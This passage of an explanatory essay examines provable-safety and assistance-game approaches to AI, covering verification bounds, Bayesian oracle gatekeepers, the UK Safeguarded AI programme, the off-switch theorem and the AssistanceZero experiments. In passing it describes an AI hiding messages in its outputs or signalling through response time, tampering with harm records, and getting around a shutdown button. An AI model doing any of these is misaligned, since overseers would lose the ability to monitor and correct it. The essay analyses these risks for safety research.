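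Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling pedestrians the way air traffic engineers model airplanes. The world model includes a range of things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. The guarantee holds only if the range includes what the person actually does.

A specification also differs from an objective. A machine that maximizes a score can always look for ways to raise it, and may find one its designers never intended. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. They also suggest using an assistance game, with a specification that requires the AI to be "provably beneficial" to the person. The world model would then have to describe how the person's behavior relates to her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody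 can learn that relationship from behavior alone.

### How one in a million becomes one in a hundred

The verifier's number holds only if the world model is *adequate*, meaning that it allows for everything relevant that can really happen. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million, given the model, and the engineers are 99% sure that the model is adequate. The proof gives no protection in the other 1% of cases, so they have to allow for the worst there:

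Pr(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

The overall bound on the chance of harm is about 1%, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million bound in the proof, because the engineers have a 1% doubt about their model. Strengthening the proof to one in a billion would still leave the overall bound at about 1%, but halving the doubt about the model would roughly halve it. The engineers would have to be 99.9999% sure of their model to reach an overall bound of two in a million with the original proof.

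The 1% is an upper limit on the risk of harm, because an inadequate model does not always lead to harm. If it led to harm at most one time in a hundred, the limit would fall to about one in 10,000. But that assumption concerns situations the model leaves out, so the engineers would need other evidence for it, such as records of how similar systems have failed.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for systems that run for a long time. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

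(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000 per day, the guaranteed probability is 99.99% for one day but only about 96.4% for a year. The paper therefore suggests deploying a system for a limited period and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. Repeating the same proof every morning would not improve the figure for the year, because each day would carry the same risk. To improve it, engineers would have to use the time to compare the model with what happened and correct the model.

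### A bound that covers many theories

Engineers may have several plausible world models and no way to tell which is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule the one member who correctly predicts a disaster. If it always follows the member who predicts the most harm, it can't underestimate the danger, but it may never approve anything.

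Their compromise is to listen to the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Suppose a gatekeeper has to decide whether to allow an unusually fast refill of the tank, and has three theories about the sensor:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of overflow if true |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is accurate | 90% | 0.1% |
| It reads slightly low | 9.9% | 2% |
| It is stuck | 0.1% | 60% |

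The chance of an overflow, averaged over the theories, is about 0.35%. The cautious bound is 60% as long as the stuck-sensor theory remains plausible.

To decide what is plausible, the method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

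then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list forever. The real probability of harm then never exceeds the highest figure on the list. The proof works because the true theory produced the evidence, so the evidence is unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

In the example, suppose every theory has a prior of at least 1% and the engineers want to be 99% sure of keeping the true one. They must set α just below 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The stuck-sensor theory, at one in 1,000, stays on the list. If later readings push it below about one in 10,000, it drops out and the bound falls to 2%.

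All of this requires the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior above zero. If the real danger is a second pump that nobody thought of, the gatekeeper might report a bound of 2% just before a flood that is certain to happen. Carey's faulty machine, which gave the disaster zero probability, had the same problem. To choose α, the engineers also need a lower limit on the true theory's prior, although they don't know which theory is true.

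Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. The player considers 1,024 possible theories of how the arms pay out. One of them is always true, so the method's main premise holds by design. With a very small α, the gatekeeper blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked almost nothing and the machine often exploded. With values in between, it did about as well as a gatekeeper that averages the theories.

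Another difficulty is that, as long as the system records harm accurately, no data can distinguish a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when the system records it. The method can keep both theories on its list, and if the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the gatekeeper can block the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues call for more work before anyone uses the bound in practice. Exact probabilities take too much computation, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

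### Is proof the only path?

A year before they joined Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the stronger claim that proof is "the only path to controllable AGI" (*Provably safe systems*, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.

They propose *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and hardware that runs only such software. In their example, terrorists use AI to design and spread a virus, and they want a barrier at every stage of the attack. Data centers would run only certified AI programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety.

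They expect that deployed software will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, a network would learn a task, and another AI would translate what it had learned into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small network that had learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool turned it into a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. Unlike addition, however, most of what people ask of a language model has no exact specification.

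Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to support their claim that only formal proof will work. According to the theorem, any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it.

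This argument is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. But it concerns only whether a proof exists. A safe machine's shortest proof might be far too long for anyone to find or store, so failing to find one does not show that a system is unsafe. The argument also covers only attacks that the axioms describe, and the side-channel attacks that Russell warned about exploit details that the axioms leave out. It does support designing systems to have short proofs, as Kang and Kim recommend.

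Omohundro later made the claim more cautiously in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), writing that a complex system without a proof of safety is "very likely to be unsafe". This engineering judgment is most plausible for software under attack, because an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw.

### Modeling Mars, viruses and people

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so flawless software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

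Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. Engineers can also run a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler, safer controller when the two differ.

This answers the demand for exactness, but a model can be too permissive to be useful. One that allows anything to happen is always accurate but rules out no accidents. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, considers it "risible" to claim that cautious models can be both correct and useful here. Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposal "vaporware", invited a demonstration that would disprove this, and said that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really had a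 guarantee. The last point is mistaken, because a guarantee depends on its world model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong.

The sharpest dispute is over requiring DNA synthesis machines to verify that DNA is safe for humans. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of an entire human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading team simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that meeting the requirement would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

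Ammann thinks a narrower check would be enough. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, software could test each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. The check is far easier than simulating a body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson also mentions DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells with gene-editing tools.

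Omohundro's simpler answer is for a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences and for engineers to prove only that the machine can't make anything else. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. But their 2023 paper described AI that would make only designs "provably safe for humans", which is a stronger guarantee. The list is much more realistic, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof can't correct the board's mistakes.

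### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that with a world model and a specification, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage. The developers of seL4 can tell users which assumptions to check, including one they know to be false, whereas nobody can list the assumptions hidden in a large model's training data. But stating an assumption doesn't make it true, and the 1% in the calculation above remains until someone finds evidence about the model.

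They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then accurate models of the world must be possible. That may be so, but a guarantee needs a model that people can audit, and the accurate one could be inside the AI, in a form that people can't read or trust.

### What would be left outside

Ammann considers the proposal well suited to electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, and unsuited to chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. It also fits poorly where the outcome depends on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood uses to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important.

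Ammann answers that many narrow uses add up. Verified software for power grids and water supplies would leave attackers, human or AI, with fewer targets. A gatekeeper that accepts only solutions to precisely stated problems could also let people use an AI that is too dangerous to talk to. To stop the AI from hiding messages in its solutions, the verifier could require a proof that each solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or refuse, and this choice conveys at most one bit of information. A reader pointed out that the AI might still signal through how long it takes to answer.

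Another reader asked what share of economically valuable work would fit such restrictions, and nobody in the discussion gave a figure. Hatfield-Dodds expects systems under such restrictions to lose out to machine learning, and thinks an AI limited to answering questions won't stay limited for long, because a user can ask it for the best next action, carry it out automatically, and ask again.

Dickson doubts that any guarantee could hold for more than a short time. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if a reliable backup is ready to take over. Suppose the tank's pump takes one cycle to stop and may add 2 more units in that time. The backup can prevent an overflow as long as the tank contains at most 8 units when it takes over. The verifier therefore only has to check that the next action won't take the tank above 8 units, and hand control to the backup if it might. It doesn't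 have to predict what the AI will do next week. This works for harms that a backup can still prevent, but a backup can't recall a virus that someone has already released.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer running it. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates that tie a proof to a particular system, along with hardware that reveals tampering. That hardware needs a guarantee too, and Tegmark and Omohundro list proving that a device would detect tampering as an unsolved problem.

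### Proofs become cheap

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro divided producing verified software into four steps: finding a method, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They considered the last two the hardest and predicted that AI would soon take them over. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs, but expected it to help little with models and specifications until it was far beyond human level, which would be too late.

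The prediction about code and proofs has come true. The ten AI agents that built lean-zip wrote both, and a computer checked the result. Verification on this scale used to take experts years, so few organizations could afford it. Engineers can now also re-verify a system whenever they change it. For example, if they learn that a sensor is less accurate than they thought, they can correct the model and have an AI redo the proof.

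Making proofs easier to produce does not make their premises true. In the calculation above, it improves the one-in-a-million figure but leaves the 1% unchanged. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the plan for a British research programme, likewise argues that as proving scales up, trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. Proof checkers also matter more, given bugs like those found in Lean.

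AI can help audit a specification by searching for cases that satisfy it but look wrong to people, such as a compression program that leaves every file unchanged. Each case it finds lets people correct one error. If it finds none, the specification may be right, or the AI may have missed the same error as the people who wrote it.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental, not just practical. The argument rests partly on a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no fast general method for solving them is known. The proof applies to the hardest cases, which designers can sometimes avoid by building something simpler.

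### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing with £59 million. It began in 2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

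Both parts of the plan have changed. The programme cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialized AI for the work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the aim is now to make society more resilient.

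In practice, ARIA's programme is starting with cybersecurity. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. When ARIA last updated its *Funded projects* page, some earlier theoretical projects had closed, others were still running, and more cybersecurity funding was open. The programme ends in 2027.

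These projects could make it much harder for an AI to break into a computer or out of a test environment. They won't prove that the AI is good for the people who use it, because a specification for secure software doesn't describe what people want.

The programme's plan includes research on the harder questions of how groups of people could agree on specifications and acceptable risks, and how an outsider could tell that a proof applies to the system in question. Dickson raised the second problem in 2024, and the plan still lists it as open.

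### What developers offer today

No leading developer offers a proof that its AI is safe. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, developers in 2024 relied mainly on tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. Tests can find faults, but they can't show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

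Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to present a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, and to include numerical guarantees in it. A safety case can contain a proof, but it can also rest on tests, monitoring or the claim that a model isn't capable enough to do serious damage. The 99% calculation applies here too. Even an argument that looks very strong on its own terms can't justify more confidence than people have in its weakest essential premise.

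Ammann points out that outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's test results unless the developer also shares sensitive data. Ammann hopes that proofs will help, because cryptographic methods can let outsiders check a proof without seeing the secrets behind it. That would work for a claim with an exact definition, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. For claims about how a model will behave, outsiders still depend on the access that developers give them. In November 2026 a UK House of Commons committee listed independent verification of safety claims as a gap in its report on AI safety and security, *Guardrails for growth*.

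## Proof as a guide to design

No proof yet covers a deployed AI system and the people around it. But Russell and Hadfield-Menell think theorems about small games can already help researchers decide what kind of machine to build.

### The plan in Russell's slides

Russell's January 2017 slides describe a plan in which researchers first define a formal problem, F, that they assume the machine "solves arbitrarily well". They then prove that a person is better off with a machine that solves F. Finally, they move the theory "gradually towards reality", which in practice means replacing unrealistic premises with better ones.

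This plan depends entirely on the choice of F. In his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell asked which mathematical problem would leave people happy with the result no matter how well a machine solved it. He proposed the assistance game, and thought that "under certain assumptions we can prove" people would be happy with the solution. He added that nobody was ready to replace ChatGPT with such a machine.

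A companion set of slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, lists what the theory still had to cover, including games with several people and several machines, and safety margins for a machine that is unaware of some things people care about.

Hadfield-Menell described a more modest use in Filan's 2021 interview for AXRP. In an assistance game, researchers can choose a strategy for the person and another for the machine, and calculate how well the two do together. Hadfield-Menell thought that, for now, the main long-term benefit of such calculations was identifying valuable research. One conclusion was that the field should invest heavily in machines that track their uncertainty about people's goals.

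Russell's recent statements are also cautious. In the abstract for a February 2025 talk at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he wrote that assistance games seem promising but that open questions remain. In autumn 2026 he gave an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called perfectly aligned machines an unattainable goal and said it is extremely hard to turn the wish for AI to benefit people into exact mathematics.

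The case for using proof as a guide to design is that a proof shows a design is possible in principle, that it exposes premises that later work can relax, and that people learn things from the mathematics that they would not learn from the argument in words.

### Is the design possible?

The off-switch theorem shows that a goal-directed machine can prefer to leave its off switch enabled if its goal is to maximize the utility of its human user, Harriet, and it is unsure what that utility is.

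However, a game can have a good solution that no machine could find in a reasonable time. Russell's plan avoids this difficulty by assuming that the machine solves F arbitrarily well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and two colleagues, examines that assumption.

In their game, Harriet and the machine play many rounds. In each round she has a preference that only she can see. She acts, the machine sees her action and responds, and both get the same reward. They do best if they settle on a good pair of rules, one for how Harriet acts on each preference and the other for how the machine responds to each action. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ possible pairs, or about 30 billion.

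Once the machine's rule is fixed, Harriet can pick whichever action gets the most useful response. Choosing the machine's rule is therefore like placing a few shops in a town so that most people live near one. Each new shop helps, but usually by less than it would have if there were fewer shops already. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this pattern of diminishing returns to find good rules without trying them all. They prove that, over enough rounds, a fast algorithm can get an average reward of at least

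1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

of what the best fixed pair of rules would get. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless RP = NP, an equation that most computer scientists believe is false.

So a fast machine cannot solve every game of this kind arbitrarily well. This limit applies to the hardest games, and many others may be easier. The limit is consistent with the theorem Russell hopes for in *Human Compatible*, which compares a machine only with others of the same computational capacity.

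The 63% guarantee also assumes that the machine and Harriet each follow an algorithm given in the paper. In every round, Harriet has to compute a plan for both players from all her past preferences, and then play her part in it. No real person would do this. The proof shows that two computers could cooperate in this way, but it doesn't establish how well a machine could do with an ordinary person.

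### Premises that later work can relax

The off-switch paper gave other researchers a list of premises to question, and they have examined many of them. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell mentioned another premise, that the person knows what she wants from the start. Someone who has never tasted tea or coffee doesn't know which she prefers, so a machine that treats her first choice as a preference will learn the wrong thing. In a later model by Lawrence Chan, Hadfield-Menell and others, the person discovers what she likes by trying several options, and the machine learns from her at the same time.

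*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never fully worked out their game in formal game theory. In the paper's version, the person sends the machine messages about her preferences, and the paper shows that she has no incentive to lie.

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), Ma, Qu and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, apply assistance games to agents based on language models. Such agents often guess early what a user wants and fail to recover from a wrong guess. Ma and colleagues think the theory predicts many of these failures. But the theory assumes that a person's goals stay fixed and come from a list known in advance, and they found that neither premise holds in conversation. A user might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla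 cake for 12, then add that it must contain no dairy.

Ma and colleagues' method has a language model propose possible goals, drop unlikely ones and rank the rest as the conversation goes on. In tests on shopping, household robotics and coding, it matched users' intentions better than methods that didn't track goals explicitly. Ma and colleagues state that they make no claims of optimality or convergence.

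Relaxing a premise usually weakens the guarantee:

| Premise that researchers dropped | What remains |
|---|---|
| Harriet never makes mistakes | The machine defers only if her error rates meet a certain condition |
| The machine knows nothing relevant that Harriet doesn't | The best machine may act without asking, unless it can tell her everything it observes |
| The machine has unlimited computing power | A fast machine can get about 63% of the best result, if Harriet follows a matching algorithm |
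| Harriet's goals are fixed and come from a known list | Experimental results, with no guarantee |

This is the dilemma Neth described, in which few machines meet the strong premises and little can be proved from the weak ones. So far, making the theory more realistic has produced better models but weaker theorems.

A proof also can't reveal an assumption that the model can't express. In the off-switch game, a single number represents an action's worth to Harriet, so the game can't represent a machine that has overlooked noise when choosing hotels. Milli and colleagues could study missing features only because they built a richer model. Russell's companion slides had already listed the problem, but nobody could have found it by checking the off-switch proof.

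### Would words have been enough?

Russell makes the basic argument without mathematics in his 2020 slides. People will press the switch only to stop the robot from doing harm. The robot aims to avoid harm but can't always tell what counts as harm, so it should leave the decision to people. Anyone who accepts these premises can reach the conclusion of Theorem 1.

Reasoning in words is less useful once Harriet makes mistakes. Her mistakes are clearly a reason not to ask her, and the machine's uncertainty is a reason to ask, but it takes a calculation to find out which matters more. The designer also needs a calculation to choose between a machine uncertain enough to defer and one certain enough to be useful. Few people would have guessed Garber and colleagues' result that giving Harriet more information can make the best assistant ask her less often.

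*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a more recent example. Harriet and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and only Harriet knows which. Two blocks are already in place, and each player will add one more. For shape A, Harriet's next block has to go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top, and the robot then fills the other place.

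Suppose she wants A, but the robot starts out 70% sure that she wants B. She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she is perfectly rational and builds as if she were alone. Someone who wanted A would certainly have made this move, and someone who wanted B would have made it half the time, so the probability of A rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

That is still below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would also have completed B. Whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of B, she can't stop it in time. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because placing a block at the side is perfectly rational for either shape.

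The solution is a robot that expects Harriet to choose her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted B, she could have made this clear by putting her block on top, so the robot can infer A from a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to reach an optimal solution in a certain class of games.

But not everyone thinks about how a robot will interpret their moves. Suppose that 30% of people want A and 70% want B, and that they all build as if they were alone. The first robot always builds B, so 70% of people get what they want. The second robot builds A for everyone who wants A, but also for the half of those wanting B who happen to start at the side, so only 65% get what they want. But anyone who learns how the second robot interprets moves can get either shape. Most people could have guessed that a robot that is too sure of itself is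 hard to correct, but probably not the two-thirds threshold, or that assuming a more rational person makes no difference.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan about a lesson from an early attempt at inverse reward design. In this method, a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what she wants, and takes into account the surroundings she had in mind. If she designed the function for parks with dirt paths and grass, it isn't reliable evidence of what she wants around lava. Hadfield-Menell wanted the robot to plan for the worst reward function she might have meant, so that it would avoid lava if it could, but the first attempt failed completely.

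An example with made-up numbers shows what went wrong. The robot can cross the lava or take a detour, and it considers two possible reward functions:

| Possible reward function | Cross the lava | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Lava is harmful | −10 | −1 |
| Lava is harmless | 0 | −1 |
| Lava is harmful, with 20 added to both scores | 10 | 19 |

With the first two rows, the worst score is −10 for the lava and −1 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. The third row adds 20 to both scores in the first, which doesn't change which option is better or by how much, so the two rows express the same preferences. The robot can't tell from the designer's choices which of them is right. But if it replaces the first row with the third, the worst score is 0 for the lava and −1 for the detour, so it crosses the lava.

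To fix this, the designer has to pick one outcome, such as staying put, that gets the same score under every reward function. The robot falls back on this outcome when it is too unsure to do anything else. It can't work out a fallback itself, because it needs one precisely when it doesn't know what to do. Designers could easily have missed this requirement in a verbal description of a cautious robot. Still, Hadfield-Menell discovered it by working out why a program had failed, not by proving a theorem.

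### A working assistant in Minecraft

Researchers had previously studied assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Russell co-authored this paper too.

The task is to build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. Both score a point whenever either of them brings the building one block closer to the plan, and both lose a point whenever either takes it one block further away.

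PPO, a standard method of training by trial and error, failed because the assistant learned to do almost nothing. It didn't know the person's plan, so the blocks it placed at first were usually wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This raised the score slightly, but they warn that the changed setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building. The theory helped them recognize this risk even though the score had improved.

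Their own method separates predicting from acting. A neural network learns to predict the plan and the person's next moves. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go and chess, then uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. In tests with a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight simulated people in training, and the choice also affected how well the assistants did. The worst assistants were trained with the two simulated people that pursued the plan almost optimally. The best were trained with simulated people that combined planning with imitation of real players, based on recordings of just five people. Assuming that the person is rational makes the off-switch proof simple, but that assumption would have been a poor guide to training here.

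They then compared their assistant with two that learned by imitation, as language models do in the early stages of training:

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Building actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts what the person would do | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| Trained on the assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

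Sixteen people also built houses with different assistants. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the new assistant often removed the other misplaced blocks.

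These results are experimental, and no proven guarantee carries over to AssistanceZero, which does not solve the game exactly because its predictions come from a trained network and its search is approximate. Nobody has proved that it defers to people, and the task has no off switch. The points also measure success exactly, which is rarely true outside a game. The study does show that a design based on an assistance game can work with real people, at least on this task. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with the full training that language models receive from human feedback.

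They suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. This training would give the assistant a reason to ask questions, but what it learned would depend on how well the simulated user and the judge represented real people.

### Confidence that a theorem has not earned

The most worrying objection is that a theorem can make people trust a design that it doesn't cover. Russell wrote of assistance games in his 2020 slides, "The better the AI, the better the outcome!" This is true only if the premises hold. In Carey's game, where a programmer has typed a wrong sign, a machine that plans better is also better at getting around the shutdown button.

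The best reply is that a theorem, unlike most verbal assurances, states its premises, so readers can check them, as Carey and Neth did. But this protects only people who see the premises, and Russell's slides called the robot "provably beneficial" without listing them. Russell has since had a similar problem with the term "value alignment". According to InternetUA, he regrets introducing it in 2014 because people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want.

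Engineers need to test any machine used in the real world to find out whether a proof's premises hold. Russell therefore went too far in his 2024 talk when he said that if researchers make AI safe by construction, "we don't have to do any testing". His practical proposal in the same talk was more careful. He said that "safe" is too general a property to define, and asked developers to prove instead that their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission. He also wanted a detector for violations and an off switch as a backup.

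### Models that leave out the hard part

Another objection is that researchers will study what they can prove and neglect what matters. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticizes assistance games for assuming that a person has a utility function for the machine to estimate. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values can't be measured on a common scale. If he was right, someone torn between a career abroad and staying with a dying parent may not assign a utility to either, and the machine would be trying to estimate something that doesn't exist.

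The usual reply is that a science has to start with simple cases. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit that draws on cryptography, argues that definitions and designs develop together, and that an impossibility result may show that researchers need to reformulate the problem. Cryptographers have made progress this way.

The 2026 paper by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues supports both sides. It lets Harriet's preferences change from round to round, which is more realistic than the original game. But it assumes that the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so nothing the machine does can affect what she wants. This excludes machines that satisfy people by manipulating their preferences, a problem Russell had called a major philosophical one two years earlier. The paper doesn't solve that problem, but it states the restriction openly and proves that without it there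 are fundamental limits on what a machine can learn.

Progress on the rest of Russell's list has been uneven. In 2024 he still called it an unproved "folk theorem" that many machines, all playing assistance games, would not interfere with each other.

### Advice that needs no theorem

A skeptic could also say that designers don't need proofs to know that a machine should be unsure of its goals, ask before acting and accept correction. The off-switch paper addresses the problem that a machine with a task has a reason to stay on, which Hadfield-Menell conceded is "relatively simple to say in English". The paper was partly meant to persuade AI researchers who dismissed this problem. Asked whether it had worked, Hadfield-Menell answered "Not really", mainly because those researchers had moved on to other concerns.

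Much of the useful advice comes from mathematics that falls short of a general theorem. Carey's wrong-sign example and Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game are worked examples that anyone can check with arithmetic. The lessons about simulated people from AssistanceZero came from experiments.

The objection is weakest against proofs that something can't be done. No experiment could show that every fast algorithm is limited to about 63% in the hardest games, or that behavior alone can never separate a person's wishes from her biases, because an untested method might succeed where the tested ones failed. Once there is a proof, designers know they need to change the problem or add a premise.

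### Pendulums and contracts

Scientists in other fields also learn from models they know are false. The usual formula for how long a pendulum takes to swing assumes the swing is very small. At 20 degrees to each side, the formula is wrong by less than 1%, and physicists can calculate the correction.

Assistance games rarely come with such a correction. In Neth's hotel example, the assistant stops deferring to Harriet if her answers are wrong just over 1% of the time. Nayebi's bound on the probability of failure quantifies how much errors can matter, but it requires a limit on the largest possible error, which testing alone can't provide.

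Economics may be a closer comparison. Economists study incomplete contracts because nobody can write a contract that covers every situation. When the Covid lockdowns began, for example, many firms found that their contracts hardly covered a pandemic. Hadfield-Menell regards a reward function as an incomplete contract between designer and machine, which helps explain why a machine should treat its instructions as incomplete. But two firms can renegotiate or ask a court what they must have meant, while a machine that pursues its reward function literally has no reason to do anything similar unless its designers give it one.

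A machine that searches for high scores may seek out the situations in which a premise is false, whereas a pendulum doesn't seek out the large swings that make the small-angle approximation inaccurate. So even if an idealization holds in most of the cases designers have seen, they can't assume it is harmless.
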